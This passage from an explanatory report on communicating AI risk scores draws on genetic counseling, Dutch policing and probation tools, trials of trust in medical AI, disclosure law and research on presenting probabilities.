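This seems a sensible way to use a score, since it prompted a second look without settling the decision. The clinicians had also reached their own view first, which helped. But the study examined whether they trusted the model, and it doesn't show who was right about the eighth infant. Sporsem and colleagues also warn of an illusion of understanding. A clinician who sees a clenched fist in a high-risk part of the video may conclude that the fist led the model to flag that part, when the cause may have been something else. Clinicians who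 believe that a model reasons as they do may check its output less carefully.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a framework that helps explain what the graph left out, by separating the gap between the user's understanding and the model from the gap between the model and reality. Replaying the video may narrow the first gap, but a clinician's judgment can match the model's output when both are wrong. To measure the second gap, someone has to follow up infants with known scores and count how many turn out to have cerebral palsy. Parents of a child with a score of 76% would probably want that count more than a graph.

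Checking the video also takes rare skill. In Norway, the clinicians who can recognize early signs of cerebral palsy work mostly in the largest hospitals, and the tool is partly meant to make early detection possible elsewhere. Explainers in the places that most need the tool are therefore the least able to check it this way.

### What a genetic counselor can look up

Like people who explain AI outputs, genetic counselors can't inspect everything behind a result, but they have much more to consult. A counselor preparing to explain a harmful variant in the BRCA1 gene, for example, can draw on a causal account. The gene carries the instructions for a protein that helps cells repair broken DNA. A variant that cuts the protein short leaves cells worse at repair, so cancers develop more often. A counselor can explain that in a minute, and it helps relatives see why the result matters to them too.

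The counselor can also look up the variant in ClinVar, a free public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. It shows how different laboratories have classified a variant, often with their evidence, and whether they disagree. Most laboratories use the same five tiers: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic (disease-causing) and pathogenic. Under the 2015 American standard, "likely" means more than 90% certain. US laboratories need federal certification to report results to patients. Many employ genetic counselors whom the counselor can call with questions.

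These resources have limits. The causal account explains why carriers have a higher risk but doesn't predict which of them will fall ill. Uncertain results are also more common in people of non-European ancestry, whom researchers have studied less. But a counselor can usually find out how much is known about a variant.

Someone explaining an AI output usually has a score, a color and perhaps a few contributing factors. The model has found patterns in data, and there may be no causal explanation for why they predict the outcome. AI tools also have no common scale, so "high risk" could mean 5% in one tool and 60% in another. The Berlin kidney tool has yellow and red areas, CAS has colored squares above a threshold, and the cerebral palsy graph had a cut-off at 35%.

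The Algorithm Register's public entry for CAS covers its purpose, inputs, legal basis and method, but gives no figure for how often its predictions came true. The EU's AI Act may improve such public records. As van Weel told parliament, it treats systems that predict reoffending as high-risk and sets strict requirements for their documentation, data quality and accuracy.

Some developers would like to give clinicians more information. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with about 20 developers of tools that use sensors, cameras or microphones to detect signs of conditions such as autism and depression. The developers expected clinicians to interpret the output and explain it to patients. Many thought tools should show which observations had mattered most, and one wanted each recommendation to come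 with a measure of its certainty. These were opinions about what tools should offer, not evidence of what clinicians now get. If developers leave the explaining to clinicians, as the CAS team left it to the intelligence officers, they also need to give clinicians the information to do it.

### Eight questions to answer first

Explainers can pass on serious errors without doing anything wrong themselves. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that estimates whether a suspect or convicted person will reoffend, in about 44,000 cases a year, partly to advise judges. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that government inspectors found the service had been using the formula for suspects on convicted people, and vice versa, since 2018. They also found that the tool did not take proper account of drug use, ignored serious psychological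 problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases its estimates were too low. The service has stopped using it.

A probation officer could hardly have discovered the swapped formulas, but the service might have, by running a few invented cases through its own version and comparing the results with those from the developers' formulas. An officer could have found out about the Swedish data just by asking which people the estimates were based on.

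Dutch News reports that OxRec was wrong 20% of the time, while the inspectors' press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gives about a quarter of recommendations. Neither figure would help a judge much, because a judge needs to know how often high scores are wrong and, separately, how often low scores are.

The cases in this section suggest eight questions for an explainer to answer before speaking to anyone.

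| Question | Why it matters: an example |
|---|---|
| What use did the developers intend? | CAS was for planning patrols, but slides based on it named suspects |
| What exactly does the score predict, and over what period? | CAS learned from reported crime, so it could miss places where people seldom call the police |
| On which people did anyone test it? | OxRec relied on old data about Swedish prisoners |
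| How common is the condition among the people here? | Cerebral palsy affects about one in ten infants in the Norwegian screening program, but far fewer infants overall |
| Is it calibrated? Of people with a score like this one, how many had the outcome? | A graph of the video could not settle whether 76% meant 76 infants in 100 |
| Does it work equally well for different groups? | OxRec underestimated risk most for drug users and people with serious psychological problems |
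| Which version is in use? | For years the probation service's version of OxRec had its formulas swapped |
| What are its known failures? | CAS probably placed many burglaries too early in the day |

Explainers can easily forget to ask which version of a model they are using, because the screen may look the same after an update. Van Weel told parliament that the police changed CAS several times in ten years and that it used statistics on neighborhood income and households until 2022. An intelligence officer who learned in 2018 that a wealthy area could turn a square red, and was still telling managers so in 2023, would have given them an outdated explanation.

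Nobody has tested whether answering these questions makes people better explainers. But answering them takes little work, because most of the answers are the same for everyone who gets a score. One person can collect them on one page for each model and check the page whenever the model changes. Before a conversation, the explainer then only has to consider whether anything about this patient or client makes the usual answers wrong, as the abnormal biopsy did for the woman whose risk estimate left it out.

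### An example with 1,000 people

The same output can mean very different things in different places. Suppose a clinic runs a model on 1,000 people, 20 of whom have a condition. The model flags 90% of those with the condition and 10% of those without it.

Of the 20 people with the condition, the model flags 18 and misses 2. Of the 980 without it, the model wrongly flags 98. The model therefore flags 116 people, of whom 18, or about 16%, have the condition. This percentage is the positive predictive value. Of the 884 people the model does not flag, 2 have the condition.

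Now suppose that a specialist clinic uses the same model, with the same error rates, on 1,000 people of whom 100 have the condition.

| | 20 in 1,000 have the condition | 100 in 1,000 have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 90 |
| All flagged | 116 | 180 |
| Share of flagged people who have the condition | 16% | 50% |
| People with the condition among those not flagged | 2 of 884 | 10 of 820 |

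An explainer who quoted the specialist clinic's 50% at the general clinic would overstate the risk by a factor of three.

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*),

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the share of unaffected people whom the model wrongly flags. For the first clinic this gives 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. Odds offer a shortcut. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of having the condition by *s* / *f*, which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the first clinic the odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 9 to 49. In the second they start at 1 to 9 and rise to 9 to 9, which is an even chance.

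The model is correct for 900 of the 1,000 people at each clinic, so its developers could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. A flagged patient who heard that figure might well think they had a 90% chance of being ill. At the first clinic, a model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 980 people but would miss everyone who was ill.

Similar arithmetic applies to the cerebral palsy tool. Parents can record the video on a smartphone, so a health service might be tempted to offer the test to every family. Cerebral palsy affects roughly 2 in 1,000 children. If the tool had the invented error rates in this example, about half of the infants it flagged in the hospital's screening program would have the condition, compared with fewer than 2% of those it flagged if all infants were tested.

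If a person at the first clinic asks what the flag means, the explainer could say that the model flags 116 of every 1,000 people there, and that 18 of those 116 have the condition. Counts like these are usually easier to follow than percentages. The explainer should add that the flag is still informative, because it raises the person's estimated risk from 2% to 16%, which is a good reason for another test but not for surgery.

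The 16% is an average over everyone the model flags. The risk is probably lower for someone whose score is barely above the threshold and higher for someone far above it. If the model gives each person a probability and is well calibrated at this clinic, that probability is a better estimate of the person's risk than the average.

Averages can also hide a group for which the model works badly. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people belong to a minority and that 5 of them have the condition. If the model flags only 3 of those 5 but all 15 of the other affected people, it still flags 18 of 20, or 90%, overall. But both missed people belong to the minority, and about 1 in 90 of its unflagged members have the condition, compared with none of the other unflagged people. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, so an explainer should ask how many people from each group the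 developers tested.

The calculation also assumes that the model's error rates are the same in both clinics, but they may differ. Patients at a specialist clinic are often sicker, which can make their condition easier to detect, and they may have other illnesses that cause the model to make mistakes. Where records exist, checking the model's results at each clinic is better than relying on the formula alone.

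### When the answers are missing

If nobody knows what the score predicts, the explainer can't explain it and should leave the score out of the decision. A missing base rate is easier to work around, because the explainer can calculate the risk for a range of base rates. With the error rates in the example, a flagged person has about an 8% chance of having the condition if 1 person in 100 has it, and about a 32% chance if 5 in 100 do. In both cases most flagged people don't have the condition, which may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to have a further test.

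Local records can help when the developers' figures are missing or come from a very different setting. Suppose a clinic looks up the last 50 people the model flagged and finds that 8 of them, or 16%, had the condition. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 29%, but even this rough check is enough to rule out a figure like 50%. The check works best for conditions that are already present. If the model predicts something that staff then try to prevent, such as kidney failure or a burglary, successful prevention will make correct flags look like false alarms.

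Often the explainer will have neither the developers' figures nor any local ones. When the transplant patient asks whether red means that he will lose his kidney, his doctor can still answer honestly. The doctor could say that it doesn't, that red means the model puts his risk above a threshold somebody chose, and that the doctor doesn't know how many patients above that threshold lose the kidney within a year. The doctor could then go through what the patient's blood tests and biopsies suggest. This may sound less impressive than a percentage, but the patient will know what the advice is based on. He should not have to make an irreversible choice because of the score alone.

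An explainer who doesn't know why the model made a prediction should also admit it rather than offer a plausible story, and should present any guess as a guess. The intelligence officers added details about old locks and student housing without knowing whether these had anything to do with the prediction, and the managers found the advice more convincing. A patient who asks why the model flagged them is likely to be just as easy to convince.

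Finally, an organization that asks staff to explain a model should give them a named person to report faults to, who has the authority to suspend the model. When the intelligence officers reported apparent faults in CAS, its developers dismissed the reports. The officers then quietly worked around the model, while stations across the country went on using it.

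## Telling people about the AI before its output arrives

An explainer who knows a model's abilities and limits can talk to the patient before the model produces a score. Genetic counselors do much of their explaining before the test, while the person can still decline it and has no result to worry about. Explaining an AI tool in advance might help in the same way. But it might just make people trust the tool, whether or not it deserves trust, and most research so far has measured trust.

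### What counselors settle before a genetic test

Before a test, the counselor and the counselee agree on what the laboratory will look for, which results are possible and whether the counselee wants them. *Whole-exome sequencing reveals genetic etiology and pregnancy outcomes in fetuses* describes how one hospital did this for parents whose unborn child had an abnormality on ultrasound. The test reads the protein-coding parts of nearly all genes at once, so it can find things nobody was looking for. Every family heard beforehand that the result might be a diagnosis, a variant of uncertain significance or an incidental finding. The session also covered the limits of the test, its possible psychological effects and the parents' options after each kind of result. Parents who know in advance that the result may be uncertain are probably less likely to mistake it for bad news.

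Genetic counselors seem to give possible results priority over how the test works. *Genetic counselors' and community clinicians' implementation and perceived barriers to informed consent* reports what 129 genetic counselors and 307 community clinicians said they covered adequately before testing for hereditary cancer risk. Among the counselors, 99% said they described the potential outcomes, but only 67% said they described the test methods. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower. The same priority makes sense for AI. Patients need to know that the score may be intermediate and inconclusive, but they can manage without knowing how a neural network works.

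The talk can also be short. In *Defining the Critical Components of Informed Consent for Genetic Testing*, geneticists, counselors and bioethicists agreed on a small list of essential topics, including that the test is voluntary and why the clinician is suggesting it. Earlier studies had found that patients wanted a simpler consent process, with the detailed and personal information given with the results. *Application of a framework to guide genetic testing communication across clinical indications* proposes replacing full counseling with a targeted discussion or a brief communication for some tests. This fits the MAGENTA trial, where dropping pretest counseling did not raise distress by more than the trial's margin. But a short talk relies on the clinician to choose the right test and explain the result properly, and there is some evidence that primary care clinicians lack the knowledge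 and confidence to do this.

### The same steps for an AI output

Taking a sample for a genetic test gives the counselor a natural moment to ask for consent. AI scores often have no such moment, because software can calculate them from existing records. In the Berlin trial, the kidney score was on the doctor's screen whether or not the patient knew about it. The patient can often decide only whether to hear the score, so the explainer has to raise the subject early, for instance at the first visit after the clinic starts using the tool.

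Adapted to an AI output, the steps might look like this:

1. Ask what the person already knows or believes about the tool. Some will think that AI never makes mistakes, and others that it is about to replace their doctor.
2. Explain which decision the output could affect. If no score would change what anyone does, there is little reason to show it.
3. Say what the model predicts, over what period and from what information, and mention anything important that it leaves out.
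4. Go through the possible results and what would follow from each. Include a middling score and a score that the clinician disagrees with.
5. Ask whether the person wants to hear the output and, if so, how: in the appointment, in writing first, or with a relative present.
6. Say who will make the decision and who will answer questions.

With the transplant patient, this might take three minutes. His doctor could tell him that a computer model estimates from his records how likely the kidney is to fail within a year, that it can be wrong, and that blood tests and biopsies will count as well. A high score would be a reason to start talking about dialysis and a second transplant, but a low one would not mean he could skip his checkups. The doctor could also ask whether he wants to see each score or hear about it only when it changes the advice. If they had had this conversation months earlier,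 he would already have known when the line turned red that this did not mean the kidney was certain to fail.

A patient's right not to know is weaker with an AI score than with a genetic test. If someone declines a Huntington's test, nobody has the result, but a patient who declines to hear an AI score still has a doctor who has seen it and may reveal it by suddenly bringing up dialysis. The doctor should explain this when asking whether the patient wants to hear the score. People in court or child welfare cases usually can't refuse the score, so asking for their consent would be misleading. It would be more useful to tell them what information went into the score and how they can challenge it.

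### A trial of talking about AI before surgery

The closest thing to a test of such a talk is a trial at a hospital in Ağrı, in eastern Türkiye. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, randomly assigned 120 adults awaiting planned surgery to one of two talks with a nurse. Half heard about AI for five to seven minutes. The other half heard about routine preparation for the operation for about as long, so that both groups would get the same amount of attention. Each of six nurses gave each talk to ten patients.

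The talk about AI had five elements:

- AI may support health professionals but does not replace them.
- Professionals remain responsible for clinical decisions.
- Information from or about AI may be general, probabilistic or uncertain.
- A professional needs to interpret such information in light of the patient's own situation.
- Patients are welcome to ask questions about AI, uncertainty, responsibility or their care.

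The script also barred nurses from telling patients that AI decides their care or is always accurate. Three former surgical patients reviewed the materials and helped remove technical and promotional wording.

The main outcome, anxiety shortly before the operation on a scale from 4 to 20, averaged 9.28 in the group that heard about AI and 12.48 in the other group. Adjusted for initial anxiety, the difference was −2.56 points (95% confidence interval −2.87 to −2.26), larger than the 2 points the researchers had chosen in advance as a meaningful change. Patients who heard about AI also felt more in control, by 3.73 points on a scale from 8 to 40, and reported more trust in the clinical team and less uncertainty about AI. Anxiety fell by at least 2 points in 48 of the 60 patients who heard about AI (80%), compared with 1 of the 60 in the other group (1.7%).

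These effects are surprisingly large. The adjusted difference is a Cohen's *d* of about 0.9, more than five times the average effect of genetic counseling on feelings in the bowel cancer meta-analysis. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen note that other kinds of psychological preparation for surgery usually have small to moderate effects. The control group's average anxiety rose slightly, which is also puzzling, because a friendly nurse explaining what will happen before an operation ought to calm some people. The drops in the AI group were remarkably uniform, which is odd for a questionnaire whose four items agreed poorly with one another at the start. Every patient's score fell by at least a point, and the published confidence interval implies that most of the drops were within about a point of the average.

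Part of the explanation may be that nobody was blinded. The nurses knew which talk they were giving, and patients filled in the questionnaire soon afterwards, while still waiting in the unit. Patients who had just heard a nurse's reassuring talk may have felt it would be rude to report being worried. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen calculate that a bias of 0.56 points, which they consider entirely plausible, would bring the effect below their 2-point threshold, while removing it altogether would take a bias of 2.56 points. They also point out that adjusting for patients' expectations barely changed the result. But they measured those expectations before the talk, so the adjustment could not account for any that the talk created. They conclude that the direction of the effect is probably real and its size probably inflated, which seems fair for a single trial in one hospital.

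Even if the whole effect is real, it is only an effect on how reassured patients felt. No AI was used in their care, and none of them saw an output. The uncertainty questions measured how unsure patients felt, not whether their beliefs were correct, and closely followed the script, which the control group had never heard. The researchers acknowledge that patients might have felt less uncertain because they had wrongly concluded that AI was definitive. The trial also did not test calibrated trust, since there was no model for patients to rely on too much or too little.

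A simple extension of the trial could ask patients, after either talk, to look at a few sample risk scores, some right and some wrong, and say what each means and what they would do about it. If the talk about AI works as intended, patients who hear it should question the wrong scores more often without rejecting the right ones.

Telling patients that professionals remain responsible is reassuring, but it is meaningfully true only if a clinician checks the output and the hospital has settled who answers for a mistake. A nurse can't control either condition, and Gökmen and Demir Gökmen warn that if they aren't met, clear communication could create trust that institutions have not earned.

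### Which facts make people trust a device

Several experiments have tested what information leads people to trust medical AI. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an invented smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose the device they would trust more. The table shows how much each fact raised the chance that patients would choose a device, and whether the fact is a good reason to trust it.

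| Fact on the label | Rise in percentage points | Is it a good reason for trust? |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | It depends on what the regulator checked |
| Accuracy is high, not low | 16.6 | Yes, if the figures hold for people like this patient |
| A health care provider verifies the results | 15.5 | Only if the provider can spot the device's mistakes |
| The device improves on usual care | 14.1 | Yes, if a fair comparison supports it |
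| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of having to opt out | 9.0 | Not for accuracy, though it matters for privacy |
| Medical experts endorse it | 7.3 | It depends on their evidence and independence |
| Developers tested it on outside patients, not just their own data | 2.8 | Yes, it is some of the best evidence that the device will work elsewhere |
| The company looks for faults instead of waiting for reports | 0.1 (not significant) | Yes, because it should catch faults sooner |

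Patients responded sensibly to accuracy but hardly at all to outside testing or active checks for faults. Yet the Dutch probation service's OxRec tool had problems in both areas. It relied on old data about Swedish prisoners, and for years nobody noticed that its formulas were in the wrong places. Approval had the largest effect on patients, although it can mean less than they think. In the United States, many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

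Zhu and colleagues suggest that validation and auditing are too abstract for most people. An explainer can make them concrete by saying, for example, that the developers tested the device on people at four other hospitals, but very few of them were over 75. The explainer may also need to go over the accuracy figures aloud. High accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people who found health information easy to read but by only 11 among those who found it harder. Most participants had a university degree, so the gap may matter more in an ordinary clinic.

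In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time. Those who read that a regulator had approved the device, or that a provider verified its results, were less likely to say that they would seek a second opinion. If the device is wrong, a second opinion may be how the patient finds out, so these two facts could make errors harder to catch. People can also trust a model too much because a human has endorsed it, whatever the label says. The device was fictional, so the experiments can't show whether anyone's trust in it was warranted. Explainers should choose facts based on what they reveal about the device, not on how much trust they produce.

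### How the clinician uses the AI

Patients' trust also depends on what the clinician uses the AI for. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features in images of the retina, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decision to 5.00 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.37 for highlighting alone and 5.28 for no AI.

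The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output.

| What the doctor did | Average trust in the decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 |
| Looked at highlighted images from the start | 5.51 |
| Judged first, then looked at highlighted images | 5.54 |
| Looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis from the start | 4.87 |
| Judged first, then looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis | 5.35 |

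When the doctor judged first, the penalty for a suggested diagnosis disappeared. In explaining why they preferred this order, many participants said they worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some said they wanted the AI as a real second opinion, which requires the first opinion to be independent. Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on incorrect AI advice if they had to make their own assessment first. The clinicians in Norway who tried the cerebral palsy tool also made their own assessment first.

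So the extra trust had a sensible basis, but the experiments don't show that it was warranted, because the scenarios didn't specify whether the doctor or the AI was right. The differences were also modest, and the participants, mostly students in their twenties, were imagining illnesses that some of them are unlikely to get for decades. Still, it is worth telling patients when the doctor judges the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. Calling the result two independent opinions would be false if the doctor had already seen the suggestion.

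What an explainer calls the tool also matters. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* compared a doctor alone, a doctor with AI and a doctor with a risk calculator (a simple formula that turns facts such as age and smoking into a percentage). The 1,185 US adults in the study trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds that people said they trusted the recommendation were about 40% lower with AI than with the risk calculator, and people were slightly less likely to say they would follow it.

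Participants may have trusted AI less partly because they had just read in the survey that risk calculators can easily explain their predictions, while AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". They were not told which was more accurate, so they couldn't know whether AI deserved less trust. A formula that anyone can follow may still be badly calibrated or, like the Gail model, leave out something important. The researchers collected these answers in mid-2024, and people may feel differently now that far more of them use AI. But the result suggests a temptation for explainers, who could probably gain some trust by calling an AI model a calculator, even though this wouldn't make the model any better.

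### Whether to mention the AI at all

Some patients don't want to hear about the AI. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a Belgian study, one patient saw no benefit in knowing and said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from two English hospitals that had tried AI software for reading heart scans. One patient wanted to know whether the result was good or bad and wasn't worried about how the staff had reached it. A developer compared the software to a book or website that a doctor might consult without telling anyone.

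Other patients in both studies did want to know. One Belgian patient wanted the doctor to mention AI because it would show that the doctor's opinion "has also been influenced by artificial intelligence". Another wanted to consider whether AI had played a part when deciding about an operation. Some English patients wanted to hear why the hospital was using the software and that someone had certified it as safe.

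The Belgian doctors disagreed among themselves too. Some thought telling patients was part of respecting their autonomy, particularly when the AI contributes to a decision. Others feared it would confuse them. A model designed to miss as few cancers as possible will also flag many harmless spots, and a patient who learns about each one may worry or ask for a biopsy that the doctor considers unnecessary.

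That is a good argument against showing patients every raw output, but a weaker one against telling them that AI is in use. Patients who don't know about the AI can't ask about it, even if they would want to. In the Belgian study's survey of 51 prostate cancer patients, 12 weren't sure whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis. Telling patients takes a few seconds and may lower their trust a little, as the German experiments suggest, but some of that caution may be healthy. Baillie and colleagues report that clinicians at the English hospitals found serious heart disease on scans that the software had classed as normal or low risk, so the patient who didn't mind how the staff reached the result was still relying on them to catch such errors.

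A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone briefly that AI is being used and what it is for, and to offer more detail to anyone who wants it. People should get a fuller explanation when the output could change an important decision, or when the clinician disagrees with it. For software that only sharpens an image, a line in a leaflet is probably enough.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the rules that matter most to explainers mostly do not apply yet. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask an organization using certain high-risk AI systems for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision relies on such a system, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in that person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Another article requires organizations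 to tell people when such a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Both rules depend on a list called Annex III, which includes tools for emergency triage, deciding who qualifies for public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and those for other high-risk systems to August 2028. The right to an explanation will probably have little practical force before December 2027. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

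The later date generally applies to AI in medical devices. Many such tools aren't on the Annex III list, so Article 86 may never cover a score like the transplant patient's. Since August 2, 2026, there has been a duty to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system such as a chatbot, but this doesn't cover a score that only the doctor sees. EU data protection law separately entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

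The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have passed laws. Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health to say so in the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Texas went further with two laws. One, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The other, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health care service or treatment, normally no later than the day the service or treatment begins. Such laws change often, so hospitals need to check the current text for their state.

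Most of these disclosure rules require less than a genetic counselor would cover before a test. A Texas doctor could comply by giving a new patient a form that mentions AI, without discussing what the AI's score might show or whether the patient wants to hear it.

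## Presenting a probability in numbers, words and pictures

Once a patient has agreed to hear a model's output, the explainer must choose how to present it. A risk of 16% can also be expressed as 16 in 100, about 1 in 6, "unlikely", or a drawing of 100 people with 16 colored in. People react differently to these versions of the same risk, and medical researchers have run hundreds of comparisons to find out how.

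### The Making Numbers Meaningful review

The largest collection of these comparisons is Making Numbers Meaningful, a US project that gathered experiments in which patients or other lay people saw the same health numbers in at least two formats. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) covers 1,119 findings from 316 papers on probabilities.

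The project sorts each finding by what readers had to do with the number, which formats they saw and what the researchers measured. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) gives the example of a study that compares percentages, bar charts and *icon arrays*, which are grids of small figures with the affected ones in a different color. The study measures whether people remember the numbers, whether they can pick out the best treatment, and which treatment they choose. It produces nine findings, one for each pair of formats on each measure. Sorting findings this way guards against concluding that a format works in general because it did well on one measure.

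The table shows the main results for people reading a single probability. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers remembering, comparing and calculating. *Part 2* (2025), by the same team, covers how likely an event seems and what people intend to do about it.

| Format | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage instead of a count out of 100 or 1,000 | No change in how likely the event seems | Strong |
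| "1 in X" instead of other numbers | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| | People are more inclined to act | Moderate |
| | It is harder to tell which of two risks is larger | Weak |
| Official European side-effect terms, such as "common", instead of numbers | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| Icon array of everyone instead of numbers | The event seems less likely | Strong |
| Icon array of everyone added to a count | No change in how likely the event seems | Strong |
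| Icon array of only the affected people instead of numbers | The event seems more likely | Strong |
| Bar chart instead of an icon array | The event seems more likely | Moderate |
| Numbers and a graphic together | Calculations are easier | Moderate |
| The same denominator for every risk | Calculations are easier | Strong |

A grade of "strong" requires at least two findings that largely agree, including at least one that is highly credible. It means the effect (or the lack of one) is probably real, not that it is large. The evidence on many other questions is too thin or contradictory to grade. For example, the review could not establish whether people remember a risk better as a percentage or as a count, or whether adding an icon array helps them remember it.

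Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose, so communicators have to decide what they want to achieve before choosing one. An anti-smoking campaign might reasonably pick the format that makes people most inclined to act. An explainer who wants patients to make their own decision doesn't have that reason to prefer it, and should be wary of any format that makes a risk seem larger or smaller than the plain number does.

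### Percentages and counts

Percentages and counts out of 100 are both good ways to state a single risk. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, Bonner, Trevena and colleagues present an international expert group's 2021 recommendations for booklets and websites that help patients choose between options. They suggest percentages for comparing two risks, because each risk is then a single number. For risks below 1%, a count may be easier, since some people find 0.1% harder to understand than 1 in 1,000.

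Even experts make mistakes with small percentages. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the same guidance, gives an example in which 30 of 10,000 people have bowel cancer, then restates this as .003% instead of 0.3%.

Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues checked all 35 of the 2021 recommendations against the Making Numbers Meaningful findings. No finding contradicted a recommendation, but support for them ranged from strong to very incomplete. Zikmund-Fisher helped write the recommendations, so the check was not independent.

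Whichever format explainers use, they need to say which people the number refers to. Bonner and colleagues describe a patient taking fluoxetine, an antidepressant, who hears of a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30% to 50% of patients on the drug have such a problem, but the patient may think it will happen in 30% of her sexual encounters. "You have a 16% risk" can be misread in similar ways. Explainers could more clearly say that about 16% of the people this model flags at this clinic have the condition. If the model predicts a future event, they should also give the period, such as one year.

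Explainers should round the numbers. In one large experiment, people remembered whole numbers best and trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place. Extra digits, as in 15.52%, also suggest a precision that few models have.

### "1 in X" and common denominators

A risk of 5% tends to worry people more when it is written as "1 in 20". Ancker and colleagues report this kind of effect in 16 of 22 findings. Bonner and colleagues describe it as small but consistent, and no more common among people who struggle with numbers, and they advise against the "1 in X" format.

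"1 in X" can also make risks hard to compare, because a larger number means a smaller risk. Someone choosing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 250 has to remember that 250 is the safer option. The evidence for this problem is weaker, though. People in two experiments were worse at picking out the larger risk with "1 in X", but two other experiments found no difference between it and counts out of 100 or 1,000.

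People calculate more easily with risks that share a denominator, such as 25 in 1,000 and 50 in 1,000. It is less certain whether a shared denominator also helps them rank or remember risks, since the review has only one usable finding on each. But using one has no downside, and explainers of AI outputs often need to. In the earlier general clinic example, 18 of the 116 flagged people have the condition, and so do 2 of the 884 others. Few people could compare those two risks in their heads. The explainer can instead say that about 155 in every 1,000 flagged people have the condition, compared with about 2 in every 1,000 of the others.

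### Words such as "unlikely"

Some patients prefer words to numbers because words seem easier to understand, but the same risk can be described in very different terms. A side effect that a drug causes in 16% of patients is officially "very common" in Europe, while the standard for US intelligence reports calls an event with a 16% chance "very unlikely".

People who read the European terms think side effects are more likely, and are less willing to take the drug, than people who read the matching numbers. For other verbal terms, the direction of the error is hard to predict. In one study, words made small risks seem larger and large risks seem smaller. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people mostly associated "unlikely" and "improbable" with things that never happen. A transplant patient who hears that losing his kidney is "unlikely"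 may therefore stop thinking about dialysis.

Adding numbers to verbal probabilities helps people interpret them as intended. *Verbal probabilities* reports an experiment in which 924 people interpreted terms from the US intelligence standard. Their interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time when the official range followed each term in brackets, compared with 32% for the words alone. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. Numbers also made it easier to tell low probabilities from high ones.

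Numbers may matter even more when a risk estimate is personalized, as most AI risk scores are. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* describes an experiment in which people estimated risks from words alone or from words and numbers. Words alone led to higher and less accurate estimates, especially for rare side effects. With words alone, people were also less accurate about personalized risks than about general ones, but adding numbers removed this difference.

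An explainer who uses both a number and a word should probably put the number first. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites an experiment in which "unlikely (20% chance)" pushed people toward extreme interpretations, while estimates after "20% chance (unlikely)" fell fairly evenly on both sides of the right answer. This single experiment tested only one word, and other evidence on combining words and numbers is mixed. But putting the number first is easy, and the explainer can leave out the word if the number is clear enough.

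### Icon arrays and bar charts

An icon array should show the people who don't have the condition as well as those who do, because four colored figures on their own make a risk look larger than the same four beside 96 white ones.

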